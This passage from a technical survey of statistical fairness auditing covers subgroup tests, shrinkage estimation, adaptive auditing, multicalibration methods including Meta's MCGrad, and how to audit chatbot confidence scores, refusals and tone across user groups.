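Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had argued for a different measure, the share of defendants labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for white defendants, so the label was at least as reliable for African-Americans. But they also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as having shares at least five percentage points below average. These flags may all reflect one problem, because the three groups are nested.

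### A faster test for a few groups

Resampling is slow because it computes every disparity hundreds of times. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes ELFA, a method that needs no resampling. The auditor gives each record a weight and calculates how unequal the weights must be to make every group's weighted disparity zero. If slightly unequal weights are enough, the data are compatible with a fair model.

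Suppose a model accepts 60 of a group's 100 members and the target is 50%. To bring the weighted rate down to 50%, the auditor multiplies the weight of each accepted person by 5/6 and the weight of each rejected person by 5/4. The test statistic is

−2 × (60 ln(5/6) + 40 ln(5/4)) ≈ 4.03.

If the true rate is 50%, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. An auditor who observes a value above 3.84 therefore concludes that the rate differs from 50%. With m groups, the weights must satisfy m conditions at once, and the distribution has m degrees of freedom.

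The method assumes independent records and bounded results, but no particular distribution. Tang and colleagues tested it on two, five and ten groups, with 2,000 to 8,000 people. Its 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of simulations, compared with 89% to 93% for the unscaled bootstrap. The bootstrap's shortfall did not shrink steadily as the samples grew, although in theory it should. Using a one-sided 95% margin on both sides would give a result near 90%, so the comparison may partly reflect how the team ran the bootstrap.

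The gain in speed is clearer. For ten groups and 4,000 people, the simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap and 28 with ELFA. A simplified version, which measures changes in the weights by squared distance, took about two seconds.

ELFA's guarantees do not cover very large group families. The theory requires a fixed number of groups, each with a non-negligible share of the population, and no group's errors may be an exact combination of the others'. A family that contains a group together with all its parts breaks the last condition when the model is fair, because the total error for men is then the sum of the errors for the subgroups of men. An auditor can avoid this by keeping only the complete profiles, but if there are more profiles than people, generally no weights satisfy every condition.

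A joint test is also less sensitive to harm confined to one group. If only one of 1,000 separate groups is badly treated, its gap must be about twice as large for the joint test to detect it as for Bonferroni. Tang and colleagues use Benjamini–Hochberg too, to flag groups, but their proof covers only groups that don't overlap.

An ELFA certificate is also weaker evidence of fairness than one from Cherian and Candès. ELFA certifies a model as fair whenever the test fails to find a disparity, so a model passes more easily when there is less data. If the model in the example had accepted 6 of 10 people instead of 60 of 100, the statistic would have been 0.40 and ELFA would have certified the model. Cherian and Candès issue a certificate only when the data rule out a disparity beyond the tolerance.

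Tang and colleagues' COMPAS result also needs caution, because its 95% interval looks too narrow. They report an interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the racial gap in the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend. With 2,174 people and shares around 60%, a textbook comparison of two groups gives an interval at least eight points wide.

### Borrowing information from related groups

An auditor can use a significance test to determine that six Hispanic women over 80 are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the test doesn't improve the estimate for them. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression improves it by using data from the many other women, Hispanic patients and people over 80 in the dataset.

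The regression predicts each group's observed rate, giving larger groups more weight. Its inputs are indicators for each race, age band and sex, an indicator for each of the 32 combinations, and group averages of medical facts such as earlier hospital visits. A lasso penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, and cross-validation sets its strength. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own rate, and strengthening the penalty enough makes it return the same rate for every group.

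A simpler relative, empirical Bayes estimation, shows the effect in one formula:

estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the typical spread of true rates between groups, n is the group's size, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of its observed rate. Suppose the average error rate is 20%, τ is five points, and σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For a group with an observed error rate of 50%, the estimates are:

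| Group size | Weight on the group's own rate (w) | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 35% |
| 1,600 | 0.96 | 49% |

If true rates vary this little, shrinkage reduces the typical error of the estimate for groups of 16 from 10 points to about 4.5.

Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as a complete population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from it. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods, including empirical Bayes, estimated the true rates much more accurately than each group's raw sample rate did, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more data, but a group of six would still have a very wide interval.

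Shrinkage can also hide harm. Suppose the group of 16 has a true error rate of 50% while every other group's is 20%. Its shrunken estimate will average about 26%, so an auditor who tolerates error rates up to ten points above average will pass the model. In practice the auditor estimates τ from the data, and the more alike the other groups are, the stronger the shrinkage becomes.

Harm that exists only at an intersection is especially easy to miss, because rates for single attributes don't show it. Structured regression can capture such harm only through the coefficients for each combination of attributes, and the lasso shrinks these most in small groups. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the amount the lasso subtracts from a group's own effect is inversely proportional to the group's size, so a penalty that subtracts 0.4 points for a group of 1,600 subtracts 40 points for a group of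 16.

This happened less severely with real data on five commercial speech-recognition systems. Black men had the highest word error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression pulled both estimates towards the mean. An auditor who uses shrinkage should therefore publish the raw counts beside the estimates.

Herlihy and colleagues also tested directly for harm at intersections by checking whether terms for combinations of race and sex improved the fit. When they treated all 4,282 audio snippets as independent, they found evidence of such an effect. But the snippets came from only 105 speakers, and the evidence disappeared when they averaged the results for each speaker. They caution that this does not prove there is no effect. The test can also give false positives. In artificial data where only the number of diagnoses mattered, it showed an interaction between age and race.

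### Choosing the next case during the audit

An auditor who can still query a model, or pay for more labels, can collect more data on groups that look suspicious. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to collect next or when to stop. For example, an auditor who checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will eventually reject even a fair model.

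Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. They test the hypothesis that the model meets a minimum accuracy in every subgroup above a certain size (5% of the population in their experiments). The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. In each round, the auditor picks any subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the model will do worse than the minimum.

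Suppose a model must be at least 80% accurate in every subgroup, and an auditor who starts with 1 unit of money bets that its accuracy is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the model meets the minimum everywhere, no choice of subgroups makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore change subgroups and stop at any time without correcting for multiple tests. In a subgroup where half of the answers are wrong, each pair of one right and one wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.5, so about 15 cases are enough to reach 20 units.

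Reaching 20 units shows that some subgroup falls short, but it doesn't identify the worst one or estimate its accuracy. The test also compares groups with a fixed standard, not with each other. Zhou and colleagues applied it to a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories of fact. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories most often. Demographic subgroups may be harder to find than these categories.

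Zhou and colleagues pair this with a second test, in which the model passes if the auditor still has not found a weak subgroup after a set number of cases. In simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed models that had a weak subgroup. A pass is evidence of good performance in every subgroup only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists.

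Other adaptive methods measure a gap between groups the auditor has already chosen. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimate how much better a language model ranks texts about one group than texts about another. They train two stand-in models that agree with the language model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. They then query the language model on the texts where the two stand-ins disagree most.

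On online comments, their method needed 144 queries to reach an average error of 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. They had deliberately given the audited model a large bias. With GPT-4.1-mini and real biographies, the method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748. It requires a pool of texts with known labels and groups, and it handles one pair of groups at a time.

Sequential methods save least when the gap is close to the legal or chosen limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* reports that evidence near these limits remains ambiguous, and that measures that depend on the true outcome are harder to audit than statistical parity.

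*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proves limits on the number of queries needed to find the largest gap in acceptance rates among several groups. Its method learns how the groups compare without reconstructing the whole model. A variant still works if the model's owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as the chance of corruption is below one half. But the groups must be separate values of a single attribute. To cover all combinations of twenty yes/no attributes, an auditor must treat them as one attribute with about a million values.

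## How multicalibration and subgroup search perform in practice

The theory of subgroup audits assumes either a learner that reliably finds violating groups or enough data to check every group. Developers usually have neither, so only tests on real data can show whether the methods are worth using. In the tests so far, the benefit has depended mostly on how good the model's original scores were.

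### The price of equal false positive rates

Kearns and colleagues tested their training game, which penalizes a learner for the worst-treated subgroup an auditor finds, on the public Communities and Crime dataset. Its 1,994 records describe US communities in the 1990s. The learner uses 122 features to predict which communities are among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor uses only 18 of those features, such as the racial make-up of the residents and the police, average incomes by race, and the share of residents who don't speak English well. It searches for a linear threshold group whose false positive rate, here the share of low-crime communities that the model labels high-crime, differs from the overall rate.

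Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models by varying γ, the largest permitted product of mass and gap. The most accurate model misclassified about 12% of communities, and the worst subgroup the auditor found had a product of 0.025. The model at the other extreme misclassified about 21%, but the auditor found no disparity. In a dataset of this size, a product of 0.025 means that one subgroup has about 50 too many or too few false high-crime labels. Removing disparities of that size added about 180 errors overall.

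A model that predicts low crime everywhere would pass the audit, because it produces no false positives, but it would be wrong 30% of the time. The fairest model therefore kept half of the most accurate model's advantage over this trivial one. Many other models fell between the fairest and the most accurate. Training was slow, but most runs levelled off after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds.

The records describe communities, so a "subgroup" is a set of communities rather than people. Kearns and colleagues also took all their measurements on the training data. With 122 features and fewer than 2,000 records, the models would probably make more errors on new communities. "No disparity" means that a linear regression could not find any.

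### When ordinary training is enough

Multicalibration should reduce accuracy less than equalizing error rates does, since correcting a score moves it towards the true probabilities. It may also be unnecessary. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compared uncorrected models with models corrected using the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a newer family of algorithms that treat the problem as a two-player game, and standard calibration methods that ignore groups. One of the standard methods, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the outcome rate among people with similar scores, without ever giving a higher score a lower probability.

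The first tests covered five tables of personal data, with 10,000 to 200,000 records each, and six kinds of model. Hansen and colleagues ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on these, mainly to try different settings. For each dataset they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, all larger than 0.5% of the data. A few combined two attributes, such as black women or married people over 60. The main measure was the worst group's calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between scores and outcome rates in that group. These are the results for MEPS, a survey of medical spending from which the models predicted medical visits:

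| Model | Uncorrected | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Neither correction helped the first three models, whose scores were already well calibrated overall. The last three had much larger errors, and the multicalibration algorithm reduced all of them. A theoretical reason to expect this pattern is that training usually minimises a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. If a model's scores for older women are too low, raising them reduces the loss, so a flexible, well-trained model has few such errors. Support vector machines are trained only to separate the two classes, and naive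 Bayes treats related features as independent evidence, so their scores are often poor probability estimates.

The column for the original algorithm contains the same number six times, and the accuracy was 83.5% each time. This is probably because the best setting gave all the training data to the correction step, which then built a predictor from scratch. If so, the algorithm replaced the support vector machine instead of repairing it, and the replacement was less accurate than the uncorrected neural network, which reached 86.4%.

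Some of the worst group's error of 0.08 may be noise. MEPS has about 11,000 records, so a group with 0.5% of them has about 55 people. If 17% of them have a positive outcome, as in the whole dataset, the standard error of the group's rate is about five percentage points, even if the test set contains all 55. The choice of measure also matters when groups are small. For the decision tree, the game-based algorithm reduced the worst group's error from 0.261 to 0.156 when Hansen and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bands. When they smoothed over neighbouring scores instead, the error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155. On datasets with more than 100,000 records, the two measures nearly always agreed.

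On three of the other four tables, correction improved the better models by 0.01 at most. The exception was a dataset of US mortgage applications, where ordinary training had left larger errors and correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. The drawback is that the model can't learn from records reserved for the correction. For neural networks, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but accuracy was highest when only 10% did. The difference in accuracy was about two percentage points.

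Using the same data for training and correction avoids this sacrifice, but it often makes the model worse. A neural network can fit its training data so closely that it makes few errors there, which leaves an algorithm searching the same data with little to correct except noise. On a dataset about credit-card default, reusing the data raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings. Across 30 combinations of model and table, the best configuration of the game-based algorithm varied among at least 15 different ones, and many configurations did no better than leaving the model alone.

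Larger models for images and text benefited more. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments:

- For a model that detects cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.
- For a model that classifies product reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression reached only 0.078.
- For a model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043. Isotonic regression did better, at 0.032, without using any information about groups.

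The toxicity test grouped comments by the people they mention, such as Muslims or black people, rather than by author.

Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group. This is sensible for a developer with a short list of groups, but it offers little guidance for audits of millions of combinations, because no one searched for the worst group outside the list.

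### MCGrad at Meta

In September 2025, a team mostly from Meta described a method that needs no list. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report that engineers often struggle to say which groups they want to protect. MCGrad asks only for the attributes, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself. It works in three steps:

1. Start from an existing model's scores.
2. Train a series of small decision trees to correct the scores, using both the attributes and the current score as inputs.
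3. Repeat step 2 with the new scores, and stop when the predictions for held-out data no longer improve.

The second step replaces the list. Because the score is one of the inputs, a tree branch can pick out women over 60 who score between 0.2 and 0.3, the kind of combination of subgroup and score band that multicalibration must check. The third step is necessary because each correction moves people into different bands. A version with only one round had more than twice the multicalibration error of the full version on 6 of 11 public datasets.

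The default settings still restrict the family of groups. Each tree has at most five end points, so one tree can use at most four conditions to describe a group, including any conditions on the score. Each end point must also contain at least 160 training examples. This protects against overfitting, but an intersection with fewer examples can never get its own correction. The stopping rule tracks the loss over everyone, so training may also stop while a small group's scores are still wrong.

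Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression on the 11 public datasets, which range from 11,000 to 3.2 million records. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, defined as the group's calibration error divided by the error that chance would produce.

| Method | Average reduction, large generated family | Average reduction, short list of groups |
|---|---|---|
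| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Another tree-based method | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |

The second column of results is a fairer comparison, because the other tree-based method and the original algorithm need a list of groups and received this one. MCGrad did best on only 5 of the 11 datasets there, but it did not receive the list.

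Hansen and colleagues found that isotonic regression is often competitive and that developers may have to give up accuracy. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict both findings, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. Tax and colleagues compared the error with what chance would produce, which shrinks as the sample grows. In a dataset of three million people, an error many times larger than chance would produce can still be too small to matter in practice. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error instead. MCGrad also started from a plain logistic regression, which misses interactions that decision trees can represent, so part of its gain probably comes from adding a better model. Consistent with this, the overall loss on these datasets fell by 10% on average.

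MCGrad now runs on hundreds of Meta's models and produces more than a million predictions per second. Its speed helped make this possible. With 1,000 groups, it added about 20 microseconds to each prediction, compared with about 1,300 for the other tree-based method and 5,000 for the original algorithm.

Tax and colleagues give results for 147 of the production models. On one platform, they ran live experiments with 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores. The MCGrad version outperformed the existing model in 24 cases and replaced it. On another platform, they compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Overall calibration error fell for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%, and log loss fell for 89%. The figures were similar for 65 models in a second period, but calibration error rose by at least 26% in the worst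 tenth of cases. The team inspected a sample of the failures from the first period and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations.

Seven of the eight authors work at Meta. Outsiders can rerun the public tests because the code is open, but they cannot repeat the production tests. Meta's willingness to deploy the method is some evidence that it works, since a worse model would cost the company money. But this is evidence about what Meta's engineers value. They refused to accept any loss in overall performance, and the team used 35 internal datasets to choose default settings that would avoid one.

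The production results also do not report error by subgroup. Log loss and overall calibration can both improve while a small group's scores get worse. So the deployments show that a multicalibration method can be fast, dependable and commercially useful at a very large scale, but only Meta could check whether it made predictions fairer for, say, older women in small countries.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

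To use multicalibration on a language model, a developer needs a score and an outcome that someone can verify. For factual questions, the score can be the model's confidence in its answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that a confidence score can be calibrated overall and still be too high for academic citations and too low for US state capitals.

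Questions don't come with a table of attributes, so Detommaso and colleagues had to create the groups. One method is to convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group questions with similar embeddings. The other is to ask a language model about each question, for instance whether it involves mathematics or needs high-school knowledge. The second method produces groups that people can understand, but it takes extra computation for every new question and depends on the model's answers.

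They tested four models on six sets of questions. For the main results, the initial score came from asking the model whether its answer was true or false and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average squared errors with clustered groups were:

| Score | Uses groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | No | 0.305 |
| One outcome rate per score band | No | 0.230 |
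| One S-shaped curve | No | 0.228 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.252 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.225 |
| Logistic regression with an indicator for each group | Yes | 0.224 |

Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would have produced an error of 0.25. The raw scores had a higher error than that, and the original algorithm only just brought it down to that level. It overfitted because it repeatedly estimated corrections from very small sets of questions. The improved version corrects all scores above or below a given value at once, instead of one narrow band at a time, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. Most of the improvement comes from using larger sets.

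Information about groups helped only a little here, and the same was true in the results by exam topic, which used groups from the language model's annotations. For law questions, the improved algorithm reduced the typical (root-mean-square) calibration error from 36 percentage points to 9, but the S-shaped curve alone reduced it to 10. For the topic "miscellaneous", the improved algorithm slightly increased the error.

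Groups mattered much more in a test on longer texts. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two models write biographies of 8,541 people whose names came from real Google queries. A language model split the biographies into claims and checked them. Liu and Wu formed 77 subgroups, each defined by one or two of the subjects' attributes in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows typical errors for Llama 2 7B, with the score based on how often a claim reappeared when the model wrote the biography again.

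| Correction | All claims | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 points | 65 points |
| Platt scaling | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.9 points | 12 points |
| Logistic regression with an indicator for each group | 1.2 points | 8 points |

After Platt scaling, the confidence score looked almost perfect on average but was off by 24 points in one subgroup. This is good evidence that good average calibration can hide failures for particular kinds of people, although taking the worst of 77 subgroups exaggerates the failure somewhat. The subgroups consist of people the model writes about rather than its users.

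Logistic regression with an indicator for each group guarantees only multiaccuracy, yet it had the lowest worst-group error for both models and all three confidence scores that Liu and Wu tried. In Detommaso and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as the best multicalibration algorithm. With a few dozen groups, a developer may therefore do as well with ordinary regression as with an algorithm that has a stronger guarantee.

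Liu and Wu also used the scores to delete low-confidence claims from the biographies. They chose the cut-off so that everything left in a biography would be true with a set probability, such as 80%. A standard cut-off hit the target almost exactly across all biographies, but within subgroups it missed by up to ten percentage points on average. Cut-offs that took the groups into account came closer. The gain was smaller than for individual claims, perhaps because there are far fewer biographies than claims to learn from.

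### Reading the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can also use that text to form groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step. It adds the resulting groups to groups based on topic.

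Their clearest example is a set of 87 answers to computer security questions, all with a confidence between 70% and 80% after multicalibration by topic.

| Reasoning | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The score looks right for the topic because two large errors cancel. Fedorova and colleagues chose this favourable example as an illustration, but they also found gains across whole datasets. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15%, without systematically worsening calibration by topic.

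| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning only | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four datasets, the reasoning groups helped more than the topic groups. The reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, even when the algorithm wasn't given the topics. Errors seem to follow similar patterns across topics. In all six topics that Fedorova and colleagues show, when the initial confidence was above 90%, ordinary calibration gave scores that were too high for reasoning that expressed uncertainty and too low for other reasoning.

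Adding groups doesn't always improve the scores, however. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for the usual step-by-step algorithms, an added group can reduce the error only if it offers a larger correction than the existing groups at some step, or if the scores for that group are still wrong when the algorithm finishes. Even then, the error may not fall, because an early correction can lead to a worse final result.

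The method only needs features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors, so the reasoning doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. If a model became unusually assertive whenever it was uncertain, a question about assertiveness could still pick out the doubtful answers. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores to train the model. Doing so would reward it for disguising its reasoning.

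All these confidence studies need answers marked as right or wrong, and the marked questions must resemble those users will ask. Predictors that Fedorova and colleagues fitted on one dataset worked best on that dataset, though those with reasoning groups transferred fairly well to the others. All three studies also used small models, and the size of the errors could be quite different in leading commercial systems.

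### A better score leaves the answer as it was

A provider could use a corrected score to attach a warning to a doubtful answer or to withhold one that is probably unsafe. If the score were too low for correct answers to questions in a regional dialect, speakers of that dialect would see needless warnings. Multicalibration could fix this if the family included groups of users, a possibility Detommaso and colleagues mention. But the groups in these studies describe questions, reasoning or the subjects of biographies, so the results don't show how well the scores work for different users.

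The correction also leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. Suppose a chatbot gives one user a full explanation of a drug's side effects and tells another, who has mentioned being 75, to ask a relative for help. Every claim in both replies may be true, so their confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated. Deleting doubtful claims, as Liu and Wu did, would not make the second reply less condescending. A multicalibrated grader could help estimate how often such replies occur, but reducing their number requires changing the chatbot.

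## Applying subgroup audits to refusals and tone

Every method described so far starts from a decision or a score. A chatbot produces text, so an auditor first has to turn each reply into a number, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, or the number of hedging words per hundred words. The guarantees that apply depend on what that number measures.

### Which parts of the theory carry over

A parity audit needs the least data, only one number per reply and each user's attributes. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that statistical parity applies only where a model makes a classification decision. A refusal is such a decision, so an auditor can treat it as Kearns and colleagues treat a rejected loan, multiplying the gap between each subgroup's refusal rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the data.

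But suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of all requests and 15% of those from a tenth of its users. The group's share multiplied by the gap in refusal rates is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chatbot passes at γ = 0.01 while refusing these users three times as often as average. Where refusals are rare, the threshold γ therefore has to be much smaller, and the audit then needs far more data.

A false refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request, is the counterpart of a false positive. To audit for false refusals, the auditor compares refusal rates across groups on harmless requests only. Each request needs to be judged harmless only once, because the judgement applies to every user who sends it.

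For tone, the auditor compares average scores instead of rates. The audit works for any bounded score, but a chatbot that is equally condescending to everyone will pass.

Multiaccuracy requires a prediction to compare with the outcome, so the auditor has to supply one. The natural choice is a baseline model that predicts refusal from the request alone. The auditor then tests whether users' attributes predict the remainder, which is the outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) minus the baseline's prediction. Suppose two equally large groups send both ordinary and borderline questions. Borderline questions make up 10% of group A's requests and 30% of group B's. The chatbot refuses half of the borderline questions and 1% of the others, whoever asks. It therefore refuses 5.9% of A's requests and 15.7% of B's. The baseline predicts both rates exactly, so the average remainder is zero in each group.

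Now suppose the chatbot refuses 60% of B's borderline questions and still 50% of A's. A baseline fitted to everyone's data predicts the pooled refusal rate of 57.5% for these questions. The average remainder is then −0.75 points in A and +0.75 in B. An audit with a one-point tolerance would pass the chatbot, even though it refuses B's borderline questions ten points more often than A's. The auditor can make the disparity easier to see by including combinations of users and requests in the group family, such as "members of A who ask borderline questions", where the remainder is −7.5 points. Alternatively, the auditor can fit the baseline to replies the chatbot gave without any information about the user.

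The baseline can also hide a real problem. If the chatbot refuses questions written in a particular dialect, a baseline that uses the full text will learn to predict those refusals, and the audit will find no gap between predicted and actual refusals. Using only a neutral paraphrase of each question avoids this because the paraphrase removes the dialect. If the audit does find a failure, correcting the baseline would only make it predict the unequal refusals accurately, without changing how the chatbot responds.

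Multicalibration fits refusals and tone least well, because it tests predicted probabilities, and neither a refusal nor a condescending tone is a prediction. If we treated a refusal as a prediction that the request is certainly harmful, and an answer as a prediction that it is certainly harmless, the chatbot would be calibrated only if it made no mistakes.

| Requirement | What the auditor needs | Refusals | Tone |
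|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | A number per reply and the users' attributes | Applies directly | Applies to each measure of tone |
| Equal false refusal rates | Also a judgement of which requests are harmless | Applies directly | No counterpart |
| Multiaccuracy | Also a baseline prediction | Applies to the baseline | Applies to the baseline |
| Multicalibration | A score that claims a probability | Applies to a safety classifier, baseline or grader | Applies to a grader |

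Some parts of a chatbot produce probabilities. For example, a safety classifier may estimate the chance that a request is harmful, and developers can multicalibrate that estimate before choosing a cut-off for refusals.

*Fair Risk Control* (Zhang, Roth and Zhang, 2024) comes closest to applying the theory to the text itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The paper's method looks for a group of prompts and a set of sensitive words whose probabilities break a fairness condition, shifts those probabilities slightly, turns the result back into a valid distribution and repeats. For instance, it could make words for professions equally likely regardless of the gender of the pronouns in the prompt. The paper's general framework extends multicalibration, but this condition guarantees a form of parity, because it compares the model's probabilities with their own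 average rather than with true outcomes. The method also requires access to the word probabilities, and equal probabilities across groups for a list of words do not ensure that whole replies are equally respectful.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that fairness in the rigorous sense of these frameworks is intractable for general-purpose models, because each combination of population and use has its own requirements and because fair components don't necessarily make a fair system. This is a strong objection to certifying a chatbot as fair in general, but a weaker one to auditing a single behaviour, such as false refusals, on a declared set of requests.

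### Observed gaps and counterfactual gaps

In the example with borderline questions, the chatbot at first ignored identity but still refused group B's requests 9.8 percentage points more often than group A's. This observed gap came from differences in what the groups asked. A counterfactual comparison, which sends the same request and changes only the user's stated or implied identity, would have found no gap.

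The observed gap shows whether some users get worse service. Suppose the borderline questions are harmless ones from nurses asking about overdoses. Group B then loses 15 useful answers in every 100 requests, and group A loses 5. The remedy is to refuse fewer such questions, but a counterfactual comparison would not show the need for it. Auditors need that comparison to test whether the chatbot reacts to identity itself, because observed rates can hide such a reaction. If 20% of one group's questions are borderline and the chatbot refuses 75% of them, it refuses 15 borderline questions in every 100. It refuses just as many from a group with 30% borderline questions and a 50% refusal rate.

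Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual comparisons that swap names miss differences in writing style and topic. They also note that an auditor can replay only the first message of a chat, since the user's later messages depend on the first reply.

The size of the gap also depends on how a request reveals the user's identity. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 synthetic requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations to several commercial and open chatbots. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, and others used features of a dialect. Stated race shifted the recommendations most, associations had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes statistically significant. An audit that uses only one kind of cue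 could therefore overstate or understate what users experience. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) also note that tests based on names or dialect measure how a system responds to those features, which is not the same as how it responds to the people who use them.

### Inventing the users

An auditor who writes the queries can create members of rare groups at will. Suppose an auditor invents 10,000 users, sets twenty yes/no attributes for each user by separate coin tosses, and collects one reply per user. Each reply then helps estimate rates for many groups at once.

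| Attributes combined | Sets of attributes | Replies per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 15,504 | about 310 |
| 20 (complete profile) | 1 | usually 0 |

In 10,000 real chats, a group with 0.1% of the users would supply about ten replies. Here, every combination of three attributes supplies about 1,250. If the chatbot refuses about 5% of requests, an auditor who tests all 760 two-attribute combinations with a Bonferroni correction can detect a gap of roughly two percentage points. For three-attribute combinations, the detectable gap is about three points. Random assignment also keeps the attributes uncorrelated. In real traffic, widowed users tend to be old, so an auditor can't easily tell whether a chatbot reacts to widowhood or to age.

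The design still can't test all of the exponentially many profiles. Ten thousand users can represent at most 1% of the 1,048,576 complete profiles, so the audit would almost certainly miss mistreatment limited to one exact profile.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this type. They generated 10,000 fictional Indians with six attributes (gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion), placed them in everyday scenes and had 14 language models rate each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality and mental health. They assigned the attributes independently, except that each person's religion had to be one in which their caste occurs. They tested all 738 pairs of attribute values shared by at least 50 people. Some attributes have many values, so 47 combinations of caste and class fell below this minimum. For these, they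 created sets of four descriptions that differed only in caste and class, and found that the two attributes interacted in 12 of the 13 open models.

Rahul and colleagues say that their design "trades realism for estimability". The design produces men described as lesbians and children with a stated sexual orientation, and a model may be reacting to the contradiction in such a profile. The ratings also concern people the model reads about, whereas first-person fairness concerns the user. Even if the profiles were plausible, few people begin a request by listing their attributes. The results don't show how many real users a disparity affects, which also depends on how large each group is and what its members ask.

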